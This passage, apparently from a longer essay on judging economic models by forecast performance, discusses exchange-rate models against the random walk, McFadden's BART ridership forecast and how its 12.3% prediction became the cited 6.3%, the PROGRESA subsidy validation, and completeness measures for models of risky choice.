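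The test had too few independent forecasts to establish that the random walk is truly better than the models. Each exchange rate had 44 year-ahead forecasts, but they overlap by up to eleven months. If the monthly surprises are independent, a rough formula for effective sample size makes these equivalent to fewer than four independent forecasts. The one-month forecasts don't overlap, and there are about 55 of them for each rate, but all four rates involve the dollar, so they are not four independent tests. Meese and Rogoff claimed only that the models were not significantly better than the random walk, which still counts against models that were supposed to explain exchange rates.

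Meese and Rogoff were less sure why the models failed to beat the random walk. They suggested that oil shocks and policy changes might have altered the coefficients, that their measures of expected inflation might be poor, and that the money demand equations might be wrong. They called any ranking of these explanations speculative.

### How a correct model can lose

Engel and West (2004), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, offered a different explanation. In the standard models, today's exchange rate depends partly on what people expect it to be tomorrow, because nobody wants to hold a currency that is about to fall. Let f stand for the fundamentals, such as relative money supplies. Then

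sₜ = (1 − b)fₜ + bEₜsₜ₊₁

where Eₜ means "as expected at time t" and b, the discount factor, is the weight on the expected future rate. Tomorrow's rate depends in the same way on the day after's. Substituting repeatedly gives

sₜ = (1 − b)(fₜ + bEₜfₜ₊₁ + b²Eₜfₜ₊₂ + …)

Now suppose that growth in the fundamentals persists at rate p:

Δfₜ = pΔfₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here Δ means the change since the previous period and e is an unpredictable surprise. If the fundamentals grow by Δfₜ today, people expect them to grow by pΔfₜ in the next period, p²Δfₜ in the one after, and so on. Growth that arrives i periods from now raises the fundamentals in every later period too, and the weights on those periods add up to bⁱ. Expected growth therefore contributes bp + b²p² + …, or bp/(1 − bp), times Δfₜ:

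sₜ = fₜ + [bp/(1 − bp)]Δfₜ

Subtracting the same expression for the previous period and substituting for Δfₜ gives the change in the exchange rate:

Δsₜ = [p(1 − b)/(1 − bp)]Δfₜ₋₁ + [1/(1 − bp)]eₜ

A forecaster can know the first term a period ahead, but not the second, which is news. As b approaches 1, only the coefficient on the first term shrinks to zero.

With p = 0.5 and b = 0.98, the coefficients are about 0.02 and 1.96. Suppose the relative money supply unexpectedly rises by 1%. It will go on to rise by another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. The exchange rate moves by 1.96% at once, which leaves only 0.04% to come, half of it in the next quarter. The ratio of predictable to unpredictable variance is

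p²(1 − b)² / (1 − p²) = 0.00013

so even someone who knew the model exactly could forecast only about 0.01% of the variance of the next change. Detecting so weak a relationship at the usual standard would take about 30,000 quarters of data, or 7,500 years.

The result depends on b being close to 1. In the monetary models, b comes from how strongly the demand for money responds to interest rates. Engel and West take values of 0.97 to 0.98 a quarter from published estimates. For most of the fundamentals they examined, p was below 0.5. If b were only 0.5, a forecaster could predict about 8% of the variance, and a few decades of data would be enough to detect this predictability.

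If the model is correct, its forecasts should therefore be almost indistinguishable from those of a random walk. In practice they should usually be slightly worse, because estimating coefficients that the random walk sets to zero adds noise. Losing to the random walk is about equally likely whether the model is correct or useless, so it is no evidence against the model.

This argument works for a forecaster who does not know the future inputs, but Meese and Rogoff gave the models those inputs. In the example above, anyone who knew next quarter's money supply could calculate next quarter's exchange rate exactly. Defending the models against the 1983 result therefore also requires assuming that exchange rates move mostly because of things missing from the current figures, such as news about fundamentals years ahead or shocks that economists do not measure. This assumption is plausible, since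 current fundamentals have a weight of only 2% in the formula. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because a large unmeasured shock can account for almost any exchange rate.

Engel and West accept that observing a random walk does little to support the models, so they tested another prediction. If exchange rates reflect expectations about fundamentals, exchange rates should help to forecast those fundamentals. Using quarterly data from 1974 to 2001 for the dollar against six currencies, they ran 36 tests of whether past exchange rates helped to predict money, prices, interest rates or output. Nine were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about two. The evidence is modest, because the tests overlap and none was significant for Canada or Britain, but it was much stronger than the evidence that fundamentals predict exchange rates.

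Two later papers are also titled *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*. Nason and Rogers (2008) extended the result to a broader class of open-economy models. The 2021 paper objects that a discount factor, b, of exactly 1 has false implications when both countries are fully modelled. For example, people in the two countries would have to insure each other completely against differences in their fortunes. Engel and West need b to be only 0.98, but the objection makes it harder to assume that b can be moved towards 1 without other consequences.

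### Structural breaks

Engel and West's argument concerns asset prices. Michael Clements and David Hendry make a more general case in *Evaluating a Model by Forecast Performance* (2005), where they deny that forecasting success is a good yardstick for models. Their argument turns on structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the relations or average levels that a model was fitted to:

1. Economies have structural breaks, and forecasters rarely see them coming.
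2. Many economic models include a long-run level to which a variable returns. When that level shifts, the model goes on predicting a return to the old one.
3. A no-change rule contains no long-run level, so it recovers quickly from a shift.
4. A model that correctly describes how the economy works can therefore lose to a rule that describes nothing. A poor model can also forecast well if nothing happens to expose its faults.
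5. The ranking of forecasts is therefore an unreliable guide to which model is the better description.

Suppose inflation tends towards 2%, closing half of any gap each year, and a model captures this exactly. The long-run level then moves to 5%, and inflation goes from 2% to 3.5%, 4.25% and 4.63% over the next three years. The model still uses the old level, so its one-year-ahead forecasts are 1.5 points too low every year. The no-change forecast is too low by 1.5 points, then 0.75, then 0.38. It has the better record, although the model's only error is the long-run level.

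Clements and Hendry illustrate the argument with a paper by Carruth, Hooker and Oswald, who took their model's good forecasts as support for the efficiency-wage theory behind it. On this theory, firms pay more than they have to because higher wages make workers more productive. But good forecasts support the equation more directly than the theory, since a different theory might lead to the same equation.

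Structural breaks also affect the tests themselves. Clark and McCracken (2002), in *Forecast-Based Model Selection in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, show that a test on the full sample tends to find a relationship if it held during any part of the period, while the result of a test on held-back years depends on when it held. They looked at whether interest rate spreads predict US output growth and whether stock prices predict industrial production, and found breaks in the mid-1980s. With breaks like these, simulated forecasts had predictive power for 1971–85 but none for 1986–2000, even though the full sample still showed a link. In this case, a forecaster can learn from the failure on held-back data that the link no longer works.

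Meese and Rogoff considered whether structural breaks could explain their findings. The period included two oil shocks and several changes of policy, but they noted that unstable coefficients need not favour a random walk.

Publishing dated forecasts limits how freely a modeller can use breaks as an excuse. A modeller who blames a failure on a break can say when it occurred, publish new forecasts from the revised model and let others score them. Without new forecasts to score, blaming a break is accommodation after the fact, and it can excuse any model. Clements and Hendry are right that one bad spell is little evidence about whether a model describes the economy correctly, but their argument is a weaker defence of a model that keeps failing after each repair.

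### Splitting the sample

Diebold objects to the procedure, not the criterion. He complains that economists now use tests like the Diebold-Mariano test, which was meant to compare forecasts, to choose between models on held-back data.

He starts from the scarcity of data and notes that the best-known methods for comparing models use all of it. In the simplest case, where one linear model is a restricted version of another, the most powerful test compares how well the two fit the whole sample. Bayesian comparisons also use the whole sample. Judging models on only part of the data therefore makes it harder to tell which is better.

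The usual justification for paying this price is protection against overfitting, which means tuning a model to accidents in the data. But a modeller can keep trying specifications until one does well on the held-back years. Diebold concludes that it is better to use the full sample and penalise complexity directly. The Schwarz criterion, for example, is

SIC = k ln T − 2 ln L

where k is the number of estimated coefficients, T is the number of observations and L measures how probable the model makes the data. Lower is better. With 100 observations, each extra coefficient adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the score, so it has to improve the fit by more than that to be worth including. Diebold still sees a use for comparisons on held-back data, as a way to learn which methods would have forecast well in a given historical period.

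The argument about wasted data seems right when the relationships are stable, but it is less convincing when they change, because a full-sample test can support a model based on a relationship that ended years ago. The penalty also counts only the coefficients in the final model, not the dozens of specifications the modeller may have tried and dropped.

Published, dated forecasts avoid both of Diebold's complaints, since the modeller can use every past observation and still can't overfit the test data. However, testing them means waiting for the outcomes, and if a hundred people publish forecasts, one of them will probably still have an impressive record by chance.

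Meese and Rogoff's test was pseudo-out-of-sample, and economists were still developing the models during the years it covered, so any overfitting should have helped the models. Diebold's objection therefore weakens later papers' claims to have beaten the random walk more than it weakens Meese and Rogoff's result.

### Where exchange rate prediction stands

Many papers have claimed to forecast exchange rates better than a random walk. In 1995 Nelson Mark reported that monetary fundamentals helped to forecast the dollar at horizons of up to four years. Others used new predictors and statistical methods, and Rossi (2013) reviewed a series of these claims in *Exchange Rate Predictability*. Many of the results did not hold when other researchers changed the currencies, the period or the method. In *Forecasting the U.S. Dollar in the 21st Century*, Engel and Wu (2023) found that the dollar's apparent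 predictability at long horizons was illusory, and they could not reject the random walk.

Models have explained past exchange rate changes better than they have forecast future ones. In *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, Engel and Wu (2025) fitted a model to monthly changes in the dollar from January 1999 to August 2023. They used real interest rates, inflation, the US trade balance and the previous month's real exchange rate, which are similar to the variables in the 1970s models, and added measures of global risk and of demand for safe, easily traded dollar assets. The model explained 25% to 30% of the variance against the euro, the pound and three other currencies, and about 40% against the Canadian and Australian dollars. If it fitted equally well outside the sample, its RMSE would be roughly 13% to 23% lower than that of a no-change forecast.

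The coefficients mostly have the signs that theory predicts. In an earlier version, Engel and Wu (2024) estimated that when the US real interest rate rises by one point, the dollar rises by 2.3% against the euro and 1.1% against the Australian dollar in the same month. Before 2000, the same kind of model fitted poorly and some coefficients had the wrong sign.

Engel and Wu also repeated the Meese-Rogoff exercise, estimating the model on a twenty-year window of data that moved forward one month at a time. The model failed the Clark-West test in the early years and passed it in the later ones. The test allows for the noise that comes from estimating extra coefficients, so a model can pass it and still have a larger RMSE than the random walk. This makes it an easier standard than the one in the 1983 table.

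Engel and Wu argue that the models started working because central banks became more credible about inflation. When a central bank does not raise interest rates by more than inflation rises, a currency can move simply because people expect it to. In their account, greater credibility reduced this source of movement. Engel and Wu show that the models' fit improved as measures of central bank credibility rose. They also find that the dollar now rises when US inflation is higher than expected, as it should if traders expect the Federal Reserve to respond.

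This is the best evidence so far that the economics in the old models was partly right, although the explanation came after the improvement it explains. Engel and Wu treat the yen and the Swiss franc separately because the standard model does not handle them well. The other currencies are not independent tests, since all are measured against the dollar. As in Meese and Rogoff's test, the inputs are values from the same month, so the model cannot by itself forecast the dollar's value next month.

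Recent attempts at real forecasting use machine learning, with mixed results. Kilic (2025), in *Virtue or Mirage?*, tested a highly flexible model on eight dollar exchange rates. With short spans of training data, it cut the mean squared error by up to 97% compared with ordinary regression, mostly because the regression forecasts were so bad. Against the random walk, the tests favoured it for only the Australian dollar, the Swiss franc and the yen.

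Filippou, Rapach and colleagues (2026) report in *Economic Fundamentals and Short-Run Exchange Rate Prediction* that fundamentals do help to predict exchange rates over short horizons once the model lets their effects vary with global financial conditions, especially the volatility of currency markets. This fits with *A Review of Research on the Unstable Relation Between Exchange Rates* (2026), which identifies frequent changes in the best predictors as a likely reason for the poor forecasts. But a model whose coefficients can change with conditions also has more ways to fit past data. Engel and Wu's account would be easier to test. If they are right, their equation should keep fitting in the months after August 2023, and it should fit less well for any country whose central bank loses its credibility.

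## A travel demand model and the opening of the BART railway

In 1971 the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) was still under construction, so transport planners in the San Francisco Bay Area had no record of its ridership. Daniel McFadden, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, saw its opening as a chance to test a new kind of model of how commuters choose to travel to work. His group would survey commuters before the trains ran, fit the model, and compare its predictions with the choices commuters made afterwards.

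Two different pairs of figures, both from the same model and the same survey, compare the predicted share of work trips on BART with the actual share. The result is usually presented as a success, with McFadden predicting 6.3% and BART carrying 6.2%. The figures that a member of the group published in 1977 add up to a prediction of 12.3% and an outcome of 6.8%.

### Predicting demand for an option nobody has used

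*The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden 2002) describes the gravity models that planners relied on at the time. These models divided a city into zones and predicted more trips between zones that had more people or jobs and were a shorter journey apart. It is hard to predict the effect of a new railway with such a model. Averaging over a zone also loses useful information, such as whether a particular commuter has a car.

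McFadden modelled individuals instead. The method grew out of a request in 1965 from Phoebe Cottingham, a Berkeley graduate student who wanted help analysing how California's highway department chose freeway routes. Each option gets a score V, a weighted sum of measured things such as cost and travel time, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / [exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(Vₙ)]

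This is the multinomial logit model. McFadden (2001), in *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish version of his Nobel lecture, connects it to the idea that people choose whatever suits them best. Suppose each person picks the option with the highest value of V plus a random term representing tastes and circumstances that the researcher cannot observe. If the random terms are independent and all follow the same type I extreme value distribution, the formula gives the exact choice probabilities.

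Dividing one probability by another gives

P(i) / P(j) = exp(Vᵢ − Vⱼ)

The ratio depends only on the two options being compared, a property economists call independence from irrelevant alternatives. A forecaster can therefore include a new option by calculating its score from its cost and travel times, using weights estimated from the old options, and adding a term to the denominator.

This property can make forecasts wrong when a new option closely resembles an existing one. If driving scores 1 for a commuter and the bus scores 0, the formula gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. Adding a train that also scores 0 lowers driving to 58% and gives the bus and the train 21% each, so the train takes the same proportion of trips from the car as from the bus. But if the train is much like the bus, most of its riders should come from the bus, and driving should stay near 73%. The formula would then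 predict a 42% share for public transport when the true share was closer to 27%.

### The 1977 test

Kenneth Train, who worked on the project, published the comparison in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977). The model had 22 coefficients, fitted to data on 771 workers surveyed before BART opened. Of these workers, 429 drove alone, 178 shared a car, 134 walked to a bus and 30 drove to one. For 68% of the workers, the model gave the highest probability to the option they had chosen. Guessing that everyone drove alone would have been right for 56%.

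In the fitted model, each extra minute of walking over the round trip lowered an option's score by 0.0689, so ten extra minutes halved its odds against any other option. Commuters acted as if avoiding a minute of walking was worth 243% of what they earned in a minute, compared with 91% for a minute on board a bus.

To forecast, Train added three options to the model: BART reached on foot, by bus and by car. A computer simulation of the transport network supplied their travel times. The constants were harder to set. Options in the model have constants for the average effect of everything it leaves out, such as comfort or fear of crime, and nobody could estimate BART's before it ran. Train gave BART reached by car the same constant and effects of household characteristics as a bus reached by car, and gave the other two options those of a bus reached on foot. Train could instead have treated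 all three like a bus reached on foot, which would have more than tripled the predicted odds of driving to BART for a household with two drivers and two cars.

The table compares the predictions with the choices of 635 workers surveyed after the opening. The last two columns leave out the option of walking to BART.

| Way of getting to work | Observed (%) | Predicted (%) | Observed, without BART on foot (%) | Predicted, without BART on foot (%) |
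|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 59.53 | 53.19 | 59.90 | 55.84 |
| Carpool | 21.57 | 20.95 | 21.71 | 22.89 |
| Bus, reached on foot | 10.71 | 11.37 | 10.78 | 12.51 |
| Bus, reached by car | 1.42 | 2.20 | 1.43 | 2.41 |
| BART, reached on foot | 0.63 | 7.53 | – | – |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| BART, reached by car | 5.20 | 3.94 | 5.23 | 5.29 |
| All BART | 6.8 | 12.3 | 6.2 | 6.3 |
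| All public transport | 18.9 | 25.9 | 18.4 | 21.3 |

With every travel option included, the model overpredicted public transport use by 37%. Most of the excess came from overestimating how many people would walk to BART. The model predicted about 48 of the 635, and the actual number was four.

A no-change forecast would have done better than the model on the broad totals. In the sample surveyed before BART, 21.3% used public transport and 55.6% drove alone. Repeating those figures would have missed the later shares by 2.4 and 3.9 percentage points, while the model missed by 7.0 and 6.3. The model beat the no-change forecast only on carpooling. The comparison is rough, since the two samples may have differed in other ways, and a no-change forecast can't predict how many people will ride a new railway. But it would have given anyone using the model reason to doubt the predicted shift to public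 transport.

### Model errors and input errors

The independence property could explain the overprediction, because treating similar bus and rail options as unrelated inflates the predicted use of public transport. Train therefore fitted two models without this property. In both, commuters first choose between driving alone, carpooling and public transport, and then pick a particular bus or rail option. One model rates public transport only by its most likely option, so a second, similar option adds little. It still overpredicted public transport use by 35%. The other combines the appeal of all the bus and rail options, and overpredicted by 22%.

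Train concluded that the independence property was not a primary cause, though it might have contributed somewhat. That may understate its role, because cutting the excess from 37% to 22% removes about two-fifths of it.

BART may also have differed from buses in ways the model couldn't capture. For example, many stations stood among car parks, which might make the walk less pleasant. Train tested whether commuters weighed walking, waiting for the first vehicle, waiting at transfers or time on board differently for BART, and found no significant differences. But the sample included only 43 BART riders, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference.

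Train then refitted the model to the later survey, with a separate constant for the option of walking to BART. The constant was significantly below zero, which Train took as evidence that something unmeasured was putting people off. But a constant absorbs whatever gap remains between predicted and observed shares, so it was almost bound to be negative for an option with 48 expected users and 4 actual ones. It does little more than restate the error, and doesn't explain why so few people chose that option.

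The remaining possible cause of the prediction error was the data on walking times. The researchers had built the simulated network for 1975 from a plan for 1980. They removed the bus lines that did not exist yet but kept the short walks that those lines would have made possible. The average walk to the bus was 1.78 times as long in the earlier sample as in the later one, although the bus system had barely changed. If the true round-trip walk was 16 minutes but the data listed 9, the model would overestimate the odds of taking the bus by about 60%.

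This is an error in an input, and it should affect some predictions more than others. Planners knew where the BART stations would be, so predictions for people driving to BART should be about right, while those for people walking to a bus should be too high. The last two columns of the table show that the predictions were 1% too high for driving to BART and 16% too high for walking to a bus. Train also expected the prediction for people taking a bus to BART to be too high by a smaller amount, and it was, but by less than one person.

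Rerunning the same equations with correct walking times would show how much of the error came from the data. Train called the diagnosis tentative and reported that hand-calculated times were being prepared to repeat the test.

McCarthy (1982) used other data from before and after the opening and found that the coefficients of a pre-BART model still applied after BART opened. The model's predictions were generally accurate once it had been updated to reflect BART's presence. This supports the view that the weights on time and cost were reasonable and that the problem was how the model represented BART. But the update probably drew on choices made after the opening, and if so, forecasters could not make a similar update before a railway opens.

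### How 12.3% became 6.3%

To see how the model did apart from its worst failure, Train removed walking to BART from everyone's options and dropped the four people who chose it. The independence property allows this because removing an option doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the others. In the results, shown in the last two columns, BART's predicted share is 6.34% and its observed share is 6.18%.

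These are the well-known figures. The table in McFadden's Nobel lecture covers 631 of the 635 commuters. Of these, 39 took BART, against an expected 40.0, and the table's shares for driving, carpooling and buses also match Train's restricted calculation to within rounding. Neither the lecture's description of the table nor the 2002 article, which gives the same percentages, mentions the exclusion.

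Dropping four people out of 635 hardly changes the observed share, but the predicted share halves because people walking to BART made up about three-fifths of the predicted riders. Both records are accurate: 12.3% is the model's prediction for the choices commuters actually had, and 6.3% is its prediction if nobody could walk to a station. Only someone who had seen the results would have had a reason to remove that option.

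In the lecture, McFadden acknowledges that the group overestimated people's willingness to use BART and was lucky to come so close, given the standard errors. In the 2002 article, McFadden describes the group as partly "right for the wrong reasons", having overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport. The 6.3% forecast had a standard error of 2.5 points, so even a correct model would land within 0.2 points of the outcome only about one time in sixteen. That standard error accounts only for imprecise coefficients, not for inaccurate walking times or a wrongly chosen constant.

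The lecture also breaks the predictions down by how each person went on to travel, which is better evidence for the model than the near match in the total. People who took BART averaged a 29% predicted probability of riding it, compared with 5% for everyone else. Luck in the total can't produce that gap, so the model had some real ability to predict who would ride, at least when BART on foot is excluded.

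Both percentages are conditional forecasts calculated after the trains began running. The coefficients came from the earlier survey, but the predictions used workers surveyed after the opening and a simulation of the 1975 network. Melvin Webber, who worked on the wider BART studies at Berkeley, recalls in an introduction to McFadden's article for ACCESS Magazine that before the railway opened, McFadden had projected about half the ridership that BART itself forecast, but Webber gives no figure. If a dated copy of that projection exists, scoring it would be a fairer test than scoring either percentage.

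The official forecasts were poor. In 1973 planners expected BART to carry about 15% of work trips, which McFadden attributes to loose gravity-model calculations and some boosterism. According to Webber, BART initially forecast 258,500 riders in 1975, but the actual count was 131,400. McFadden's model was much more accurate than the planners' 15% with a forecast of 6.3%, and modestly more accurate with one of 12.3%.

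But official rail forecasts are an easy benchmark to beat. *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* (Steins, 2005) summarizes research on 27 rail projects, where passenger forecasts were 106% too high on average and nine out of ten were too high. Scaling down BART's ridership forecast by that average gives about 125,500, within 5% of the count, without any theory of how people choose. Nobody had that average in 1973, so this correction also relies on hindsight. Still, it shows that halving an official forecast was likely to make it more accurate, so a close prediction of half as many riders is limited evidence for the theory behind it.

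Later accounts dropped most of the qualifications. Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden* describes the model as predicting the share of Bay Area travellers who would use BART, although the figures come from 631 people's journeys to work. *Estimating Demand*, a textbook chapter, attributes the 15% to a survey that asked people whether they would ride. That version would support trusting what people do over what they say, but it conflicts with McFadden's account of where the number came from.

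A track record should use the 12.3% figure, because it covers every option commuters had and wasn't chosen by looking at which predictions had failed. The 6.3% figure is useful for Train's purpose in 1977, which was to find where the model failed. A modeller who wants credit for a restricted forecast has to name the restriction before seeing the outcome. The modeller also has to choose the specification beforehand. Train chose this one after extensive testing on the earlier survey, which is legitimate, but choosing the version that best matched the later survey would have been accommodation.

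### Predicting a school subsidy from families who did not get it

A randomised experiment in Mexico allowed a cleaner test of the same design. From 1998, the PROGRESA programme paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The government had randomly assigned 320 villages (14,856 households) to receive the programme and 186 villages (9,221 households) to serve as controls. Payments averaged about $55 a month, roughly a quarter of family income, and more than three-quarters of the money was for schooling.

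Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, fitted a model of parents' decisions about births, schooling and child labour. They used only families who had received no subsidy, which were those in the control villages and those in the other villages before payments began. Todd and Wolpin then predicted the subsidy's effect and compared this prediction with the difference the experiment had found between the two groups of villages.

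None of the families in the fitting data had ever been paid to send a child to school, so the model had to learn about subsidies from something else. Todd and Wolpin used children's wages, since a child who goes to school gives up what they could have earned. A simplified version shows why this can work. Let y be the family's other income, w the child's wage and s the subsidy. The family has

y + s if the child attends school

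y + w if the child works

An unsubsidised family with income y + s and a child's wage of w − s has the same two amounts to choose between as a family with income y, a wage of w and a subsidy of s. For example, with an income of 500, a wage of 100 and a subsidy of 40, a family has 540 if the child does not work and 600 if the child does. A family with an income of 540, a wage of 60 and no subsidy has the same choice. Comparing families that face different wages therefore shows how a subsidy would change behaviour, provided parents treat the two kinds of money alike.

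Todd and Wolpin report that the predictions were close to the experimental results. The published version, Wolpin and Todd (2006), *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, also fits the model without data from after the programme began.

The Mexican prediction was easier than the BART one in one important way. Mexican families already had schools, so the data reflected how parents felt about schooling, and only its price was new. The BART forecast needed a constant that nobody could estimate. The Mexican outcome was also easier to interpret because villages were assigned at random, so the control villages showed what would have happened without the payments. The BART comparison mixed the railway's effect with everything else that changed between the two surveys.

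Todd and Wolpin made their prediction after the experiment, with access to its data, so Diebold's objection to tests on held-back data applies here too. Although the experiment included 24,000 households, it tested the model on only one subsidy schedule.

The wage argument is also open to question, because data from families who received the money suggest that the grant raised enrolment by much more than an equal cut in child wages would have. If so, a model that treats the two alike could match the overall effect only if other errors offset this one. That would matter because Todd and Wolpin also used the model to simulate programmes that Mexico had not tried, including subsidies of half and double the size and a bonus for finishing junior secondary school.

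## Models of risky choice in prediction contests

Todd and Wolpin's experiment tested their model on only one subsidy schedule. Researchers who study choices between gambles can test a model on dozens or even thousands of new problems, because inventing a problem and paying people to answer it costs little. In a typical problem, participants choose between a 10% chance of $100 and $10 for certain, and the model predicts what share will gamble. In another version, participants state the certain payment they would find just as good as the gamble, which economists call the gamble's certainty equivalent.

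### Two theories and one pair of gambles

Both options in the example pay $10 on average. Expected utility theory usually assumes that each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. A common version gives a prize of z dollars the utility z^α and weights it by its probability. With α = 0.8, the gamble has an expected utility of

0.1 × 100^0.8 = 3.98

which is also the utility of a certain $5.62. The theory therefore predicts that people will take the $10.

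Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, treats gains and losses separately and replaces each probability with a decision weight. One common formula for the weight is

w(p) = δp^γ / [δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ]

With δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, a 10% chance gets a weight of 23%. If α is still 0.8, the gamble is now worth about $16, and the theory predicts that people will take it. Expected utility could make the same prediction with α above 1, but a 90% chance of $100 would then be worth more than $90. Prospect theory gives a 90% chance a weight of only 73%, which makes that gamble worth about $67, so it can explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

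People facing the same problem choose differently, so a model also needs a rule that turns the value of each option into the share of people who choose it. McFadden's logit formula is one such rule. If each dollar of difference in value changes the log odds by 0.1, prospect theory predicts that 65% of people will gamble and expected utility predicts 39%. If 58% gamble, the squared errors are 0.005 for prospect theory and 0.036 for expected utility.

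### The choice prediction competitions

Psychologists have long known of problems on which one theory or another fails, but they often designed those problems to expose the failure, so they are a poor guide to how well a theory predicts in general. Ido Erev, Eyal Ert and Alvin Roth therefore organised three competitions with randomly drawn problems, whose results appeared in 2010. Participants read the prizes and probabilities in one competition and had to learn about the options by trying them in the other two.

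For each competition the organisers ran two experiments with the same methods and with problems drawn from the same distribution. They published the data from the first experiment and the scores of several baseline models, then challenged other researchers to predict the results of the second, which they kept hidden. They scored predictions by the average squared gap between the predicted and observed shares of people choosing an option. Keeping the results hidden avoided the main weakness of pseudo-out-of-sample scoring.

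Fourteen teams entered. For described gambles, a version of prospect theory with a random element predicted best. For gambles learned from experience, the best models assumed that people rely on a few past outcomes. Someone who remembers five draws from a gamble with a 10% chance of winning has a 59% chance of remembering no win, and may then treat the win as less likely than it is, whereas prospect theory's weights imply that people treat it as more likely than it is.

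Erev and colleagues ran a larger competition in 2015, with problems drawn from a space that included 14 well-known anomalies. Their baseline model, BEAST, starts from the average payoff and adds tendencies such as pessimism and avoiding immediate regret. The most successful entries were variants of BEAST. The winning approach in a 2018 competition used BEAST's predictions as an input to a machine-learning algorithm.

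Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021) report in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* that machine learning algorithms sometimes predict only modestly better than existing economic models, and they suggest noise in people's choices as one possible reason.

In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a study of nearly 10,000 choice problems, far more than any of the competitions had used. They trained neural networks on the choices, some with the structure of existing theories built in and some without. The more flexible networks needed more data but predicted better once they had enough. In the study's preferred model, the way people value prizes and probabilities can vary from problem to problem.

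Later work qualified this result. In 2024 Tobias Thomas and colleagues found signs that Peterson's online participants chose more randomly than people in laboratories, and that a network trained on their choices had therefore partly learned noise specific to that dataset. Ori Plonsky, Erev and colleagues reported that their combination of BEAST and machine learning predicted choices more accurately than neural networks trained on large datasets. Researchers have since tested language models on similar tasks.

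### How much of the error a model could remove

Suppose 60% of a population would take a gamble, and an experiment samples 50 people. The share who take it will vary by chance, so even someone who predicted the true 60% would have an expected squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 / 50, or 0.0048. For a single person's choice, the expected squared error would be at least 0.24. No theory can have a lower expected error without more information about the people choosing.

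Fudenberg and colleagues therefore score a model by its completeness:

completeness = (benchmark error − model error) / (benchmark error − best achievable error)

If the errors are 0.25 for the benchmark, 0.16 for the model and 0.15 for the best achievable prediction, completeness is 0.09 / 0.10, or 90%. The model has removed only 36% of the benchmark's error, but no model using the same information could remove more than another 0.01.

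The best achievable error is unknown, but with enough data a lookup table can estimate it. Fudenberg and colleagues used 8,906 certainty equivalents from 179 students in Zurich, who had all valued the same 50 lotteries. They split the answers at random into ten parts and predicted the answers in each part from the average answer to the same lottery in the other nine. This table of averages contains no theory, but each average uses about 160 answers, so no other rule based only on the prizes and probabilities is likely to do much better.

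The benchmark, which values each lottery at its average payoff, had a mean squared error of 103.81. Prospect theory's error was 68.43 and the table's was 65.58. Prospect theory therefore reduced the benchmark's error by 35.38, compared with 38.23 for the table, which makes it about 92% complete. Nearly all of prospect theory's remaining error comes from students giving different answers to the same question. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, found that expected utility was only 11% complete. Its fitted exponent was 0.98, so it was almost the same as the benchmark.

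One of the other two tasks is to predict which action a first-time player will take in games where two players each choose one of three actions. The Poisson cognitive hierarchy model assumes that some players choose at random, others pick the best reply to random play, and more sophisticated players reply to a mixture of the less sophisticated ones. In the other task, people wrote down eight imaginary coin flips that were supposed to look random, and the models predicted the last flip from the first seven. Both coin-flip models, one by Matthew Rabin and one by Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos, assume that people expect runs to reverse.

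| Task | Model | Benchmark error | Model error | Lookup-table error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing lotteries | Prospect theory | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Games with no plainly inferior action | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games where actions outside the model could earn the pair much more | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Games with one clearly best reply to random play | Cognitive hierarchy | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
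| Imitating coin flips | Rabin | 0.25 | 0.2494 | 0.2441 | 10% |
| Imitating coin flips | Rabin-Vayanos | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

For the lotteries and coin flips, the errors are mean squared errors. For the games, they are the share of wrong predictions.

The 97% for the last set of games is due in large part to how the researchers selected them. According to the 2019 version, the model's prediction in every game they studied was the best reply to random play. The last set contains the games in which that reply is most obvious. The predictions are good, but they provide no evidence for the model's higher levels of reasoning.

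The low figures for coin flips show that the theories missed patterns in the data. A lookup table that used only the number of heads in the first seven flips achieved 59% of the possible improvement, about four times as much as the better theory.

Completeness also depends on the information the model can use. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the Zurich students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, the table's error on the other lotteries was 55.45, compared with 65.58 in the original analysis. Prospect theory, fitted separately to each group, was 96% complete. A model can be nearly complete for one set of inputs and still predict better with better inputs.

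### When the data are thin

A lookup table works badly when it has few answers for each question, because each average is then noisy. If individual answers vary around their true average with variance σ² and the table averages n of them, its expected squared error on a new answer is

σ² + σ²/n

Only the first term is unavoidable. The second makes the best achievable error look larger than it is, so models look more complete than they are.

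Fudenberg and colleagues reran their tables on random subsets of the data. With a tenth of the lottery answers, the table's error rose to 69.47, above prospect theory's 68.43 on the full data, which would make the theory 103% complete. With 30% of the coin-flip data, the table's error was 0.2479, which would raise the Rabin-Vayanos model's completeness from 14% to 38% without any change in its predictions. With a tenth of the coin-flip data, the table was worse than guessing.

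The full coin-flip dataset has about 164 strings for each of the 128 possible openings. By the formula above, the table's error of 0.2441 still includes about 0.0016 of sampling noise. Removing that noise would lower the model's completeness from 14% to roughly 11%. The same correction would change completeness for the lotteries by less than one percentage point.

Outside the laboratory, researchers can seldom observe many people in exactly the same situation. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, notes that lookup tables are therefore unsuitable for most observational data. Researchers can use a flexible machine-learning algorithm instead. Because the algorithm may miss patterns too, an economic model's completeness measured against it is an upper limit on the model's true completeness.

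### Credit for fitting data that a model could have failed to fit

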